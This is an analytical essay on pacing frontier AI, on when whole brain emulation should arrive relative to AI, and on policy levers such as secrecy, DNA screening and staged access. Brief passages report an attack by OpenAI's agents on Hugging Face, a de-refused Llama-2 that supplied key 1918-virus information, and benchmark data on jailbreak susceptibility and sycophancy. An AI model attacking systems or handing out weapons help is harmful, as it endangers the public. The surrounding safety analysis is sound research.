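By the end of November the companies had begun to accept outside evaluators and to propose specific limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The American government had also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In early December the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #197*, a weekly survey of the field, that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluators.

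Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of both self-improving AI and frontier development generally. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, and that a regulator could block the release of a model it found too dangerous.

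Anthropic also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. If a company produced a new model every three months, a 14-day wait would prevent it from using its newest model for AI research about 15 per cent of the time. A 90-day wait would last almost until the next model arrived, so AI research would always depend on models about one generation old.

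Tech Trenches questions how anyone outside Anthropic could verify either measure. Nobody else saw the original date for the training run, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches accepts that some real delay is likely, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed the run by more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could in principle check both measures, but they would need permission to see the relevant records and publish their findings.

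OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the system. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, which is the problem of trust that Katzke and Futerman describe.

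OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and lower is better. Companies can easily compare perplexity if they all use the same text and divide it into words in the same way. But perplexity mostly reflects what a model learns in its first stage of training, so a developer could keep it steady while making the model much more capable through later training or better tools.

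OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. In the race model, publishing them could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much developers gain from shortcuts. Publication would be more clearly useful as part of an agreement that set a limit, because rivals could then use the figures to check that others were keeping to it, as well as to see how far behind they were.

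In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that the audits would have any force, and thinks companies have already given evaluators less access than they promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant developer. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because he values AI's benefits and believes developers can make it safe. Reliable inspections could address the concern about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons.

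## Splitting a technology into parts: whole brain emulation

Funders and governments can rarely speed up or slow down a whole technology. They pay for microscopes, computers or research groups, any of which may help a different technology more than the intended one. This matters for whole brain emulation, the running of a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Someone can believe that emulation would be good for humanity, want brain scanning to improve sooner and models of learning to come later, and still oppose a project to build an emulation.

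### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes that cause a brain's outputs, from a simulation, which only matches the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would contain the memory, if the person had it.

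Building one takes three main inputs:

- Scanning shows which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Methods with enough detail destroy the brain, because technicians have to preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices or swell it with a gel, and then photograph it through microscopes.
- Models of neurons describe how each cell responds to signals and how its connections change as the person learns.
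- Computing power runs the models on the scanned wiring.

In Sandberg's forecasting model, emulation can't arrive until scanning and computing power are both good enough and some project can afford the computers. The date therefore depends on the slowest input. Getting another input ten years earlier doesn't make emulation arrive sooner, but it can change what happens once the slowest input arrives.

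### Which input arrives last

Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), trace this idea to Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the order of the inputs affects how much warning people get before emulations arrive. Hanson discussed how the order might affect society.

If computing power arrives last, scientists already have a scan and working models, but their emulation runs slowly or is very expensive. Only governments and large companies can afford one, and everybody else can watch the price fall. If the models arrive last, cheap computers and finished scans already exist, so one discovery about neurons lets anyone who has both run emulations in large numbers. Such a discovery is hard to predict and easy to copy. If scanning arrives last, the cheap computers also exist already, but the first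 builder needs a large scanning plant, which few organisations could afford or hide.

| Input that arrives last | Cost of running the first emulations | Who can make them | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High, then falling | A few rich organisations at first | Years |
| Scanning | Already low | Owners of a large scanning plant | Some |
| Models of neurons | Already low | Anyone with a scan and enough computers | Little |

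*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an online assessment from 2026, estimates that an emulation would now cost about $40,000 an hour to run, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. If computing costs halved every two years, an emulation would cost the same as the professional after about 15 years. If the scans and models were ready today, society would have those 15 years to adjust. If the models took another 30 years, the first emulation would cost little more than a dollar an hour, and emulations could begin replacing human workers almost at once.

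Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude for this reason in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers are slower. This supports speeding up scanning and modelling, but not computers, because faster computers would make the transition more abrupt if the other inputs were still missing.

More tentatively, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. A larger first population would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate. The two suggestions partly conflict, because an abrupt transition is more likely if scans accumulate while scientists are still working on the models. The suggestions are compatible only if scientists can model neurons accurately without understanding how the whole brain produces thought,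 as supporters of emulation generally hope.

### The case for hastening emulation

An emulation of a kind person would start with that person's kindness. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts this with synthetic AI, which programmers build from the ground up. They would have to work out how to specify values such as fairness, and then how to make the system adopt them. With an emulation, psychologists could use what they know about people to look for antisocial tendencies. Brains also tolerate small errors. The first emulation would be only about as capable as a person, and Eth notes that none of the seven billion people then alive had managed to take over the world.

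The research might also help before anyone completes an emulation. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the research could lead to better links between brains and computers, which might help people align AI with human values.

The claim about motives is weaker than it looks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that drugs, lost sleep and small genetic differences can noticeably change how people think and feel. If the models of learning were slightly wrong, the copy might seem normal for a few minutes and then gradually become "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent after someone duplicated it, sped it up and gave it great power.

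Competition could also decide who gets copied. Eth discusses Hanson's prediction that companies would mostly copy the most profitable workers, regardless of how kind they were. Hanson expects emulations of these workers to be smarter, more careful and more law-abiding than most people, which would help them avoid mistakes with AI. But he also expects their economy to be more competitive than ours, and Eth concedes that this could produce a tighter race to build AI.

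### Bostrom's two objections

Bostrom worries that an attempt to build an emulation may first produce brain-inspired AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person's brain. According to Eth, this could easily happen because brain-inspired AI needs a better general understanding of how brains work, while emulation needs more detail and more computing power. A half-finished emulation programme could therefore provide enough understanding to build the AI long before it had enough detail to build an emulation.

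Bostrom considers brain-inspired AI more dangerous than either whole brain emulation or AI designed without copying the brain. It would be as messy as a brain, so its makers would struggle to give it the goals they chose, and it would lack the human motives that come with a faithful copy. Eth describes a J-shaped curve in which AI gets less safe at first as it becomes more like a brain, and becomes much safer only when the likeness is nearly complete.

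The second objection applies even if the programme succeeds. In a passage reproduced on the web page *brain emulation*, Bostrom writes that people would still face a transition to synthetic AI, which is ultimately more powerful. Developing synthetic AI first could leave humanity with one dangerous transition instead of two, as in his argument about nanotechnology.

Eth replies that emulations could make the later transition much safer. They might think a thousand times faster than biological people, and could use that speed to study AI safety or to give an AI far more feedback about human values. But other emulations could use the same speed to build AI. If both kinds of work went a thousand times faster, they would finish in the same order as before, as with Bostrom's universal accelerator. Eth's reply holds only if emulations are more careful than people or better at cooperating, and he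 gives some reasons to expect both.

### When Bostrom's conclusion changes

Let a be the risk from synthetic AI if it comes first, e the risk from introducing emulations, and b the risk from synthetic AI if emulations have helped to prepare for it. Let p be the chance that an emulation programme produces brain-inspired AI instead, and m the risk from that AI. If the programme settles which technology comes first, humanity's chance of survival is:

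p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − e)(1 − b)

Without the programme, the chance is 1 − a. Suppose a = 30%, e = 5%, b = 15% and m = 50%.

| Assumptions | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of brain-inspired AI | 81% | 70% |
| 20% chance of brain-inspired AI | 75% | 70% |
| 50% chance of brain-inspired AI | 65% | 70% |
| No such chance, but emulations don't make AI safer | 67% | 70% |

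With these numbers, the programme is worthwhile if p is below about 35 per cent. The last row shows Bostrom's second objection on its own. If emulations don't make the later transition any safer, they only add a danger.

People who are optimistic about synthetic AI have much less reason to support the programme. If a were only 10 per cent, and emulations halved it to 5, the programme would barely raise the chance of survival above its original 90 per cent, even if it could never lead to brain-inspired AI. A 1 per cent chance that it would lead to such AI would be enough to make the programme harmful.

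Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation in *Superintelligence* mostly match this calculation. Promoting it makes more sense to someone who is very pessimistic about controlling synthetic AI and not too worried about brain-inspired AI, a second transition or a world of many competing powers. It also makes more sense if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a programme that can't make emulation arrive first might still hasten dangerous AI through its partial results.

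Eth looks for inputs that help emulation more than they help brain-inspired AI. He favours tiny probes that could record what happens inside living brain cells, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them, while brain-inspired AI could be developed without them. If he is right, such probes would make p smaller. But they would also teach neuroscientists how brain circuits work, as Eth acknowledges, so it isn't obvious which technology they would help more.

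### Conflict, computer security and openness

Because an emulation is a program, anyone who controls enough computers can run copies of it. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore connect the danger of emulation to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can reliably keep others from using their processors, but it is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

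A country that stole its rivals' computing time could suddenly acquire a large workforce of engineers or hackers, so its rivals might feel pressed to attack first. The size of this workforce would depend on when emulation arrives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of the advanced chips used in 2026, so a thief with a million of them could run 50 emulations. If emulation arrived later, after better chips and programs had reduced the requirement a thousandfold, a million chips could run 50,000. This is another reason to think emulation would be safer if it came sooner.

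Computer security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. In 2014, Eckersley and Sandberg wrote that openness makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They found some reason to believe that security was achievable, and tentatively recommended open science and free software. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 is a reason to be less confident that computers can be secured, though one attack doesn't show that they can't be.

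At a 2023 workshop, Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, instead stressed keeping technical insights confidential. Secrecy makes it harder for AI developers to use the results, but publishing them helps prevent one group from becoming the only owner of emulations. A team worried about both dangers can't fully protect against either without increasing the other.

### How far scanning and emulation have come

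Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Scanning has still improved greatly. Scientists have mapped every neural connection in a small worm, *C. elegans*, and in several adult fruit flies. They have also scanned whole brains of young zebrafish, and in 2025 they were checking the computer's tracing of the neurons. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent zebrafish work.

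Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Newer methods may be much cheaper. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and an AI tool from Google that checks tracings. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an optimised system could photograph a human brain for about $4 billion. However, nobody has yet combined the fast microscopes with the tissue preparation that this estimate assumes.

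Recording living brains is harder. Researchers can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every electrical pulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. Scientists need such recordings to fit their models and check whether an emulation is faithful.

Models of neurons are further behind than scans. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for nearly forty years and still can't emulate the worm faithfully. The most advanced model of the whole animal moves realistically but can't learn, because its connections never change. One likely reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out many of the ways neurons influence each other. Barry Bentley told the 2023 workshop that when two of the worm's neurons are active together, they are directly connected in only about 1 per cent of cases.

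Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but they cannot yet emulate a brain. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion highly simplified neurons on 14,000 processors, at about 1/120 of the brain's speed. Nobody knows how much more detail a faithful copy would need. A scientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says there is no consensus on what counts as "good enough".

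The rules by which neurons learn therefore look like a strong candidate for the last input to arrive, and that order gives the least warning. They are also the input that makers of brain-inspired AI would most want.

Max Schons, who worked on the 2025 report, guesses that a first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. His guess assumes success with smaller brains first, and he says the date could be off by 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that AI that matches people generally will come first, probably within 5 to 10 years. Even with that AI's help, emulation would take roughly another year or more, because neurons need months to grow in a laboratory and technicians need months to test the process on mice and scan a human brain. If this is right, Bostrom's condition about timing is not met, and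 speeding up emulation could make it arrive before such AI only if governments also held AI back for years.

### The dispute over emulation research

By 2023 many researchers expected powerful AI sooner than they had before, and some wondered whether emulation could catch up. That May, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss it. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents speeding up emulation as a form of differential technology development, and gives three conditions for it to work: AI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up considerably, and doing so must not create other risks.

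Some participants thought progress could be very fast. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, thought somebody might upload a human brain within five years and that scanning one would cost less than $100 million. Later estimates make that look far too optimistic. There was also concern that understanding human thought might speed up AI. Participants voted to give small grants to three projects. The largest grant, $3,000, went to a comparison of scanning methods. The programme of a follow-up workshop, Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), included a talk on AI safety and connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring.

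In 2026 a critic argued on an online forum that the third condition fails by default. The critic thinks a complete emulation would help humanity enormously, but that solving only 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would do harm. On this view, a team must be able to copy parts of a brain, such as a patch of cortex or a rule by which neurons learn, before it can copy the whole. AI developers could then take the useful part and train the system to make up for whatever was missing, which would add ability without making the system any more human.

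Suppose complete success is worth 100 points and partial success is worth minus 20. A project that makes real progress is worth funding only if its chance of complete success is above 1 in 6. The critic thinks the chance is low, because a human mind depends on many separate features of the brain and some will be much harder to copy than others.

The critic also considers two ways around the problem. A single secret project might develop whole brain emulation without publishing anything, but the work would take many people many years, and knowledge tends to leak. A team might instead copy the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out learning, which is the dangerous part. The copy would act like a person for perhaps half a minute and be about as useful as existing language models.

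The argument has little historical support so far. The critic accepts that AI developers seem to have taken few ideas from neuroscience, and says this is because neuroscientists haven't yet understood enough to be worth copying. That may be true, but if so, past experience can't confirm the danger. There is better evidence that people want such ideas. According to the critic, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm".

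*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI arrives would hasten that AI by only about a day. The figure is very rough. It comes from an appendix, and Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote most of the appendices, according to a note on the paper's forum version. The figure is also an average, so it is compatible with the critic's claim that a successful project would be dangerous. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of hastening AI by 100 days averages out to one day.

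One commenter agreed about projects that aim at a complete human emulation but defended connectomics, building on a case that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made in 2023. The defence treats the cortex separately from the rest of the brain. The cortex seems to use a fairly uniform method of learning, which AI developers would want to copy. But neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and can study it in small samples, so a map of the whole brain would add little. A map also shows the wiring at one moment, and shows little about how it changes.

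The parts of the brain that produce innate drives, such as loneliness or compassion, contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Scientists work out the details of about ten groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years at that rate. A wiring map would help them choose which groups to study first. Understanding these drives might help people design an AI with good motives, but developers don't need that understanding to make an AI powerful, so they probably won't gain it on their own.

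This is a good reason to treat connectomics separately from the rest of emulation research, but the two can't be fully separated. The microscopes that map innate drives can also map the cortex, and some people think developers could train AI directly on large amounts of brain data. The benefit is also uncertain, because knowledge of human drives may not apply to an AI that works very differently from a brain. A funder could reduce the risk by mapping the regions responsible for innate drives before the cortex.

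### Whether to distrust such trades

More generally, the critic objects to accepting a little acceleration of a danger in return for a lot of safety. In the critic's view, AI safety researchers have made this trade repeatedly with bad results, and their funders couldn't tell in advance which projects would do harm. Some such projects may be worthwhile, but because they are so hard to identify, the critic would keep a strong presumption against any of them, even after hearing a good argument for one.

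Marginal reasoning makes it easy to rationalise. A scientist who enjoys mapping brains can choose among several inputs, several possible orders and many uncertain probabilities, and will usually find, perhaps in complete sincerity, some combination that makes the work look helpful. The defender of connectomics agrees, and describes researchers who honestly believe that their new AI methods promote safety but who, in the defender's opinion, only bring the danger closer.

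Suppose funders receive 100 proposals that would slightly hasten a danger for the sake of safety, and only 20 would do more good than harm. The funders approve 80 per cent of the good proposals but also 40 per cent of the bad ones, so they fund 16 good projects and 32 bad ones. If each good project gains 3 points and each bad one loses 2, the funders do 16 points of harm overall and should have refused everything. If they approved only 10 per cent of the bad proposals, they would fund 8 bad projects and do 32 points of good overall.

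A presumption against such trades is therefore wise while judgement is poor, but it shouldn't be absolute if people can find a better test. The critic gives no count of past successes and failures, and measuring how far any piece of safety research hastened AI is very hard. The defender replies that each trade needs its own assessment, and that dismissing them all because earlier ones went badly is like ignoring every warning of disaster because earlier prophecies were false. Nearly all published work on AI safety has at least a tiny chance of speeding AI up, so refusing every such trade would rule out almost all of it. The defender would treat acceleration as a serious harm, but one that a large enough safety benefit could outweigh.

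The defender also proposes a test for safety research, which is whether its results help make powerful AI safe without being needed to build it. Some researchers publish a result because safe AI requires it, without noticing that any powerful AI would require it. Somebody would have found that result before powerful AI arrived anyway, so publishing it early hastens the danger and gains little. A result that helps with safety but isn't needed to build the AI may never appear unless somebody funds the work. Research on innate drives seems to pass this test, while research on how the cortex learns fails it.

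The critic doubts that the test will find much of value. Work that avoids the central questions about intelligence may be safe to publish, but it may also fail to explain how a very intelligent system keeps or changes its goals. That would limit what connectomics could achieve without making it harmful.

The defender imagines a basic map of the human brain by about 2040 or 2050, after years of work on smaller animals. Funders could approve only a mouse map for now and decide in advance what would make them stop, such as evidence that AI developers had used the map to build more capable systems. People who don't work on brain mapping should judge whether that has happened, because the researchers would have a strong incentive to conclude that it hadn't.

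## Comparing the available interventions

Most arguments about whether to support or stop a technology leave out other options. For example, a funder who declines to pay for a map of the whole human brain can still fund a map of one region, or a study of how AI developers would use such a map.

| Option | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fund a protective technology | Universal vaccines | The results also help people build the danger |
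| Slow one input | Limits on sales of chip-making machines | Builders find another input or supplier |
| Replace a risky method | Vaccines for wild animals that don't rely on a spreading virus | The safer method works less well, so people keep the old one |
| Withhold or stage publication | Secrecy orders on patents | Others make the same discovery, and honest researchers can't build on it |
| Give defenders access first | Early access to an AI system that finds software flaws | The system leaks, or defenders are slow to use it |
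| Prepare institutions before arrival | Inspectors and draft laws | Officials prepare for the wrong problem |

The vaccine example shows that a yes-or-no question can leave out safer options. Some biologists have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, which would be cheap but might get out of control. Sandberg points out that a vaccine without a live virus could do the same job with less risk. If researchers use a virus, they could look for ways to stop it from passing on its modifications.

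### Counting the months

A funder can compare interventions by estimating how many months each would speed up or slow down the protective and dangerous technologies, and how much those shifts would change the risk. Suppose each month of protective lead cuts the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.3 points because people have less time for work such as training inspectors and negotiating treaties.

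A project that brings protection forward by six months and the danger by one adds five months to the lead and takes away one month of preparation. The longer lead lowers the risk by 1.0 points and the lost preparation raises it by 0.3, so the risk falls by 0.7 points overall. If the project instead brings the danger forward by three months, the lead still grows by three months, which lowers the risk by 0.6 points, but the three lost months of preparation raise it by 0.9, so the risk rises by 0.3 points overall.

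If a project brings protection forward by p months and the danger by d months, it lowers the risk by:

0.2(p − d) − 0.3d = 0.2p − 0.5d

With these rates, a project helps only if it brings protection forward by more than two and a half months for every month it brings the danger forward. Someone who checks only whether protection comes forward by more than the danger does will approve many projects that fail this test. The formula also covers delays to the danger, for which d is negative. Delaying the danger by two months is worth 1 point, as much as bringing protection forward by five months, though the delay may be much harder to achieve.

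Both p and d should leave out whatever would have happened anyway. Suppose another laboratory would have reached the same protection two months after the first project, using a method that doesn't help anyone build the dangerous technology. The first project then brings protection forward by only two months. If it still brings the danger forward by one month, it raises the risk by 0.1 points.

Replacement can also make a project look better. If a rival was about to publish the dangerous part of the result, the project barely affects the danger, and the full six months of protection are worth 1.2 points. But if three laboratories each reasoned this way about the other two, each would count its own harm as nothing even though together they brought the danger forward. They should therefore also ask what would happen if all three held back.

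A funder who doesn't know d can sometimes find out before paying. If p is six months and d is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 months, funding the project lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average. If a small study could reveal d first, the funder would go ahead only if d were 0, 1 or 2 months, and the average reduction would be 0.42 points. The study would therefore add 0.22 points, slightly more than the project achieves without it.

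Constant monthly rates are only a rough approximation, because the value of an extra month of lead drops from high to low once everybody has the protection.

### Speeding up protection

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Project probably brought the nuclear bomb and the Moon landing forward by a decade or more. Sandberg considers them bad examples because rivalry between nations drove both and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a better guide to what a patient government can do in peacetime.

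The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total volume shipped has doubled. At that rate, the price halves after about three doublings. This takes a little over nine years if the volume doubles every three years. If subsidies shorten the doubling time to two years, the price halves in a little over six years, about three years sooner.

This calculation assumes that modules get cheaper because more of them are made. Making more probably helps, since workers gain experience and manufacturers standardise their methods. But cheaper modules also sell better, and research elsewhere would have produced some of the improvement anyway. The price curve alone therefore can't show how many years the subsidies gained.

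Money has different effects at different stages of research. Early work in a new field often teaches people a lot, while later discoveries take more work. Some technologies need a large investment before they improve much, so a small grant might achieve nothing visible. Sandberg suggests looking for neglected problems and simple technologies, and thinks unglamorous work is often a good sign.

Speeding up protective technologies may also be easier politically, because researchers usually resist cuts to their field but welcome new money. Sandberg expects this advantage to disappear when people see the situation as zero-sum.

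### Slowing research through secrecy

During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, including some for radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. In November 1945 the office lifted most of the remaining orders at once, so the secrecy could last anywhere from a few months to five years, depending on when the inventor had applied.

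Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later invention. He compared later citations of secret patents with those of other patents from the same year and technical field. Among companies outside the government's war research, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The gap was clearest in patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have caused a "lost generation" of follow-on work, but inventors eventually returned to the ideas.

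The orders also seem to have kept the inventions hidden. Gross tracked words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books rose sharply only from 1945.

This is good evidence that secrecy can delay research by a few years, though it has gaps. The patent office recorded citations only from 1947, so some early follow-on work is missing. Officials might also have become choosier about which inventions to hide, but Gross found little sign of this. His study can't show how much secrecy slowed foreign engineers working independently on the same problems.

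Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift outlasted the orders, continuing until at least 1960. A government that wants only a short delay could therefore end up changing what companies work on for fifteen years.

Gross found no detectable loss of citations among the government's own research contractors. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may have let useful work continue. But they also had a government customer, so sharing may not fully explain the finding.

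Withholding a result usually delays protection as well as danger. With the invented rates above, secrecy that delays the danger by two months and protection by four lowers the risk by 0.2 points, but if it delays protection by six months, it raises the risk by 0.2 points. Secrecy is therefore a better choice when defenders don't need the result or can get it privately.

### Replacement and displacement abroad

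In 1996 the US Congress stopped federal funding for research in which scientists create, destroy or harm human embryos. This ruled out most federally funded work on embryonic stem cells, and a 2001 policy allowed federal funding only for work on existing cell lines. The field survived in the United States and elsewhere. Sandberg reports that private funding continued and that individual states paid for research to stop it from moving overseas.

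A restriction on online gambling had more effect. A 2006 law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. People could get around it, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of an online market aimed at Americans. An input is a good target only if builders would struggle to do without it. Gambling companies could not easily replace the banking system, whereas stem-cell researchers could switch funders.

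Suppose a country does half the world's research on a dangerous technology and cuts that research in half. World research would fall by 25 per cent if nobody else reacted. If other countries make up 60 per cent of the loss, it falls by only 10 per cent. If the work that moves also becomes twice as dangerous, because the new laboratories are less careful, total danger rises by 5 per cent even though there is less research.

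A government can limit displacement by acting with other countries or by targeting an input that few places supply. It can also offer researchers a safer project, giving them less reason to leave. Sandberg observes that academic research follows funding readily, "perhaps too readily", so offering safer projects is more promising for university scientists than for companies with a valuable product.

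### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online in any sequence they specify. To make misuse harder, suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Because this screening restricts access for only a few people, it should hinder protective research much less than a general limit on DNA would.

Sandberg argues that DNA suppliers need better methods than comparing orders with lists of known pathogens. He adds that new safeguards will be necessary as laboratories acquire small machines that make DNA on site.

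In a test of screening that the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Even if 37 had refused, a buyer could still have obtained the fragments from the last one. Screening therefore depends heavily on the worst suppliers, so a rule that covers every supplier may achieve more than a better program that only the best ones use.

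In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs often failed to recognise them. After their makers updated them, the programs caught an average of about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

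The team also used staged publication. It warned the makers of the programs before publishing, so defenders could repair their software without waiting for the details to become public. It arranged for a non-profit organisation to vet anyone who asked for the most sensitive data.

Rules on synthetic DNA have lagged behind the science. A 2024 White House framework was meant to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory safeguards in December 2025.

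Funding rules give suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but a buyer without a public grant can ignore the rules. A law requiring every supplier to screen would close that gap within one country, though some dangerous orders would move abroad if suppliers there had no such duty.

### Giving defenders access first

Security researchers have long given defenders a head start. When Google's Project Zero finds a flaw in a program, it reports the flaw to the program's maker and normally waits 90 days before publishing the details, so the maker knows exactly what to fix and roughly how long it has.

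Staged access to an AI system's cyber-security abilities, as with GPT‑6 Astra, is less precise because the system might find thousands of flaws that nobody has listed. Defenders' head start helps only if they find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good system.

If defenders with early access can repair a fifth of the remaining serious flaws each month, about half will remain after three months and a quarter after six. If a rival is three months behind and will release its system to everyone, OpenAI can give defenders only a three-month head start, however long it restricts its own system. Defenders also need time to distribute the repairs, and a hospital that installs them a year late is exposed for that year.

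OpenAI had already seen how quickly others can catch up. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT‑2 for fear of misuse, then released the model in stages through November. By August, two researchers from Brown University had published their own version of the same size. Astra would be far more expensive to copy, but OpenAI's rivals also have far more money than the two researchers had.

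Giving more organisations early access allows more repairs but raises the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of letting an attacker use the system, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent with 20 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. It makes sense to start with organisations that maintain widely used software, because their repairs protect the most people. But this gives large companies an advantage over small ones, so the order of access should depend on who can protect the public rather than who is the best customer.

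Staged access requires the developer to keep control of the system. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) describes an exercise in which Esvelt's group asked participants to seek an AI model's help in obtaining the 1918 virus. The ordinary version of Llama‑2, an openly available model, usually refused. A version retrained to remove its refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information. The participants might have found this information elsewhere, though more slowly. Once a developer has published a model, it can't later restrict access to defenders.

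### Whether AI safety improves separately from capability

Applying the formula to AI safety research requires estimating how much the research also speeds up AI. Nobody can measure this directly, but researchers have measured how closely scores on safety tests track general capability. These measurements help identify the safety improvements that would probably come anyway as AI became more capable.

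In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of language models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in chat models' results. The researchers then checked whether the models that scored well on capability also scored well on safety, where a higher score always means safer. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means they are reversed.

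| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

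For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, report higher scores on these tests and present the result as progress in safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

How researchers measure a property can matter as much as which property they choose. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the error in a model's confidence to a penalty for uncertain answers, and lower scores are better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 90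 per cent of the time and always reports 99 per cent confidence gets a better score of about 0.10. Among the chat models tested by Ren and colleagues, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with Brier scores and 20 per cent with a measure of calibration alone.

If the correlation is high, a funder has reason to expect larger models to improve the property without extra help, so funding work on it would bring protection forward very little. Ren and colleagues similarly advise researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. In their results, flattery and knowledge useful for weapons both increased in larger models.

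But the correlation doesn't show that research on a safety property speeds up AI. It describes differences between finished models, whereas d depends on what one project would cause. For example, a cheap way to make models more truthful might help developers sell them and finance larger ones, while a method for detecting false answers might do little to help with either, even if developers tested both with TruthfulQA. A low correlation isn't enough to recommend a project either, because a test can be unrelated to capability and also measure nothing important.

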